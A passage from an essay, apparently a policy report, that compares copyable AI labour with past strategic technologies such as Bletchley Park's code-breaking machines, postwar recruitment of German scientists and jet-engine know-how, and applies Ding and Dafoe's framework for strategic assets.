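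The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* makes a similar argument about the present. It says the United States is treating AI like the nuclear bomb, which a country either has or lacks, even though AI improves gradually and most benefits whoever uses it most widely. China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, while the US military can take more than a year to certify a model and its supplier. The robot figure is stronger evidence than the certification delay, because the Pentagon installed Gemini quickly.

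Ding's mechanism may work differently for copyable labour. Electricity spread slowly partly because countries had to train thousands of ordinary engineers, whereas AI copies are already trained. A government short of engineers might use them to redesign its offices and factories, which electric motors could not do. The benefits of electricity took decades to appear, but those of AI could come sooner wherever a shortage of skilled people is the main obstacle.

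### Wartime code-breaking machines

The closest precedent for multiplying skilled mental work comes from Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre in the Second World War. Germany enciphered much of its radio traffic with the Enigma machine, whose settings usually changed every day. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed the British bombe, an electromechanical device that could test 17,576 rotor positions in about 20 minutes. The first entered service in March 1940, and Britain had about 200 by the end of the war.

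The bombes' work could be divided almost perfectly among machines. If the rotors could be in any of 60 orders, one machine would take 20 hours to test them all, and twenty machines would take one hour. But each run needed a crib, a correct guess at some of the words in a message, and people had to supply the cribs. Bletchley Park had about 9,000 staff by early 1945. Extra bombes would have been useless without good cribs, just as extra AI chemists would be useless without a laboratory.

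Britain's code-breaking advantage was also fragile. In February 1942 German submarines began using an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and Britain lost most of its access to their messages for ten months. Germany cut off this access without building a better code-breaking machine or discovering that Britain was reading its messages. A state whose AI finds a flaw in a rival's software can similarly lose its advantage when the rival makes a routine update.

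When Britain's wartime codebreaking machines worked, naval commanders could use the results within hours to send convoys around German submarines. But they couldn't act on every message, because that would have revealed to Germany that its cipher was broken. Britain kept most of the codebreaking secret until the 1970s. Governments could probably hide an AI workforce's discoveries for years too, but they would also have to be careful that using the discoveries didn't reveal them.

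In 1944 Bletchley Park began using Colossus, an electronic machine for attacking a different German cipher, and it had ten of them by the end of the war. A few people who knew of Colossus went on to build early computers, though secrecy kept its design from most other engineers. Experience with the machines helped people design later computers, but the machines did none of the design work themselves. An operator can also move an AI agent from codebreaking to missile design by the next morning, which no one could do with a bombe.

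### Scientists recruited after 1945

After Germany's defeat, the victors gained skilled workers faster than they could have trained them. Operation Paperclip brought about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to the United States over the following years. On 22 October 1946, the Soviet Union rounded up more than 2,000 specialists and sent them east with their families. Ding and Dafoe describe skilled migrants in general as a "free" asset for the receiving country, because another country has paid for their education.

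The German recruits brought experience that documents did not contain. Wernher von Braun and his colleagues had built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and the US Army put them to work on its own rockets. The Soviet Union launched a copy of the V-2 in 1948. But Soviet engineers led by Sergei Korolev designed the rocket that put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957, and by then the Soviet Union had sent most of its German recruits home. Von Braun's team, the more famous group of recruits, launched the first American satellite almost four months later.

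After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed to recruit German rocket engineers such as Wernher von Braun. Neither state could copy them, and the supply of people with their skills was fixed, so each engineer who went to America was one fewer for the Soviet Union. An engineer working on a missile also couldn't work on a submarine at the same time. A state that starts a million copies of an AI model takes no workers from another state, unless the two are competing for the same chips.

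The scientists were harder to steal than AI workers, because a rival could persuade one to defect but could not take a whole team by copying a file. They also trained younger engineers, so their knowledge stayed in the country after they retired. A state that lets AI do the work without teaching its own people would not get that benefit.

### When stolen plans are not enough

Most of these leads ended when rivals learned to make the same thing. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this has become much harder for advanced weapons. Britain's battleship HMS Dreadnought entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship about three years later. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged that China had still not caught up, despite extensive spying.

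The interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) explains why stolen designs are not enough to copy an engine. The designs may be out of date or leave out how to make a material or fit the parts together. A slight change in the width of a turbine's cooling holes can destroy an engine. The missing knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts never write it down, and it is spread over so many people that kidnapping one engineer would not help. China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in a decade, yet its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

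Small risks add up across an aircraft's parts, as they do across the steps of a long project. If an aircraft has 1,000 essential parts, each 99.9% likely to work, the aircraft has only a 37% chance of working. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

The argument has limits. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that governments would not need export controls if technical difficulty alone stopped copying, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which states can buy advanced weapons. China has also since built the J-20 in large numbers with its own engines, so the delay was long but not permanent. A recent US Air Force analysis, reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons*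 (2026), focuses on use rather than manufacturing. It argues that American success came mainly from making stealth one part of a coordinated air campaign, and that China wrongly attributes it to advanced technology. The Air Force has an interest in praising its own methods, but the history of radar is consistent with its point. Ding and Dafoe describe how Germany's navy began work on radar in the early 1930s without telling the air force. German radar detected British bombers at the start of the war, but no fighters took off.

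Earlier strategic technologies were harder to steal when they depended on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot fully write down. In War on the Rocks, a defence publication, Gilli and Gilli quote the remark that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A thief who takes the drawings for a jet engine cannot use them without understanding them. But a thief can run an AI model's weights without understanding them, even though nobody can fully explain what the model has learned.

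Their argument still applies to the machines that make advanced chips, and to weapons that AI helps to design. A leader could therefore lose its advantage in AI labour within months but keep for many years a missile or submarine that the labour produced. To keep a military advantage, it would have to turn discoveries into hardware before its rival caught up in AI.

### What makes an asset strategic

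Ding and Dafoe offer a way to decide which technologies deserve a government's attention. They propose the formula

*strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation*

Importance means economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that firms and individual armed services ignore because it falls on others. Nationalisation here means the extent to which the externality affects one country more than its rivals, not state ownership.

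Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any one of them is not strategic. Infantry need machine guns, but almost any country can make or buy them. Basic medical research has large externalities, but its benefits soon reach other countries. Even nuclear weapons may score low if governments already take full account of their effects.

Ding and Dafoe then distinguish three kinds of externality, which they call strategic logics. The cumulative logic applies where early success makes later success easier and keeps newcomers out. Their example is aircraft engines, because each generation of engineers learns from building the last. The cumulative logic applies to copyable labour if AI workers improve their successors or earn the money for more chips. Open-weight models weaken this effect, since a newcomer can download a model that is only months behind the best. In 2021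 Ding and Dafoe expected early leads to be short in military uses based on open civilian research, such as image recognition, and longer where AI had to be built into a complex weapon.

The infrastructure logic applies to assets that improve many other activities, as railways did. Private investors spend too little on them because most of the benefit goes to other people. Ding and Dafoe consider this the most important logic for AI. It also fits copyable labour, since the same copies could help a tax office, a shipyard and a hospital. But a state gains on its rivals only if the benefits stay mostly at home. When a company posts AI-written proofs online or rents AI workers to foreign factories, much of the benefit leaves the country.

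The dependency logic applies when an essential supply comes from few sources and someone could cut it off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany relied on for explosives until a British blockade stopped the shipments. Ding and Dafoe distinguish such supplies from nuclear weapons and stealth technology, which a state does not have to keep buying. AI workers can fit either category. A state that has downloaded a model can keep using it, but a state that rents AI workers needs a constant supply of their labour and cannot stockpile their work for a crisis it has not foreseen.

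A policy that makes sense under one strategic logic can do damage under another. Winston Churchill faced this conflict when he considered converting the British navy from coal to oil. Oil made ships faster and extended their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and had to import oil from distant countries. A government deciding whether to run its ministries on a foreign AI model faces much the same choice. Export controls involve a similar conflict. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote, so refusing to sell to China put pressure on it but risked handing the sales to Japanese and European competitors.

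American policy towards Japan in the 1980s shows how easily governments choose the wrong targets. In 1986 Washington designated the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports. Many of the tools were standard models that several countries made, and the limits held back new European suppliers that would have reduced American dependence on Japan. Officials overlooked Avtex, a clothing-fibre company that was the only source of a rayon needed for missiles and rockets, until it announced its closure in 1988. "AI" is at least as broad a category as machine tools, since many models can do routine translation, but in 2026 US agencies found no equal to Mythos for finding software flaws.

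### One more general-purpose technology, or something new

*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, groups AI with electricity and telecommunications. It calls the term "arms race" misleading, especially for countries other than the United States and China, because growth from such technologies need not come at anyone's expense. On this view, most governments should worry less about building the best model than about useful applications and secure supplies. The essay also dismisses superintelligence within a year as fanciful. The slow rise in national productivity supports the essay's view so far, but AI's results in mathematics since the essay appeared in July make it unwise to assume that AI will change the economy as slowly as electricity did.

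In *National Power After AI*, Daniels and Chang (2021) agree that the change will take decades but expect it to alter what makes a state powerful. Before the industrial revolution, they argue, a group's military strength depended mainly on how many people it could arm. Afterwards it also depended on factories and resources. As machines take over mental work, computing power and organisations able to use AI could become similarly important. A state with a small population might then gain most, because its population would no longer limit the size of its skilled workforce. Daniels and Chang also warn against judging power by total population or output. In 1938 Japan had about half the population and a tenth of the output of the United States, yet built a navy that could challenge it.

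Others think replacing labour itself has no precedent. Ferguson quotes the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work" that is also improving at whatever job a displaced worker might retrain for. Steam engines took over heavy work, and people moved to jobs that needed judgement or skill. If AI takes those jobs too, it is unclear what work people would move to next.

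The nearest precedent in Ferguson's paper concerns horses. Britain had about 1.3 million horses in 1811 and 3.3 million in 1911, despite decades of steam railway building, probably because goods still had to get to and from the stations. Petrol engines then took over that work too, and by 1965 only 21,000 horses remained in British agriculture. Human labour might similarly stay valuable for as long as it is the bottleneck, then lose its value quickly. The comparison fails because people, unlike horses, can own the machines and make the laws.

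The view that stresses AI's novelty is stronger on cost and on successors, since no earlier technology could supply general skilled labour on demand or do research on its own replacement. The historical cases support the other view on how long it takes to turn a new capability into national power. Only code-breaking produced results almost at once, and the armed forces that received them already knew how to use them.

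| Case | Cost of one more unit | Scarce input | Time until rivals matched it | How it became power | Visible to others? | Helped make its successor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High at first | Plutonium, enriched uranium | 4 years | Threat of destruction | Tests yes, numbers no | As a trigger for the hydrogen bomb |
| Steam and factories | An engine, fuel and staff | Coal, skilled mechanics | About a century | Wealth, ships and arms | Yes | Powered mines and machine tools |
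| Electricity | Low once the grid exists | Engineers, redesigned factories | A few years to build, decades to use well | Higher productivity | Yes | Powered later inventions |
| Code-breaking machines | A machine and its operators | Cribs, code-breakers | Not before the war ended | Better-informed commanders | No, until the 1970s | Gave a few computer builders experience |
| Recruited scientists | Finding another person | A fixed supply of experts | About a year | Missiles and rockets | Partly | Trained younger engineers |
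| Copyable AI labour | Chip time | Advanced chips | Roughly 3 to 10 months for open models | Research, cyber operations, perhaps growth | Data centres yes, results no | Does part of the research |
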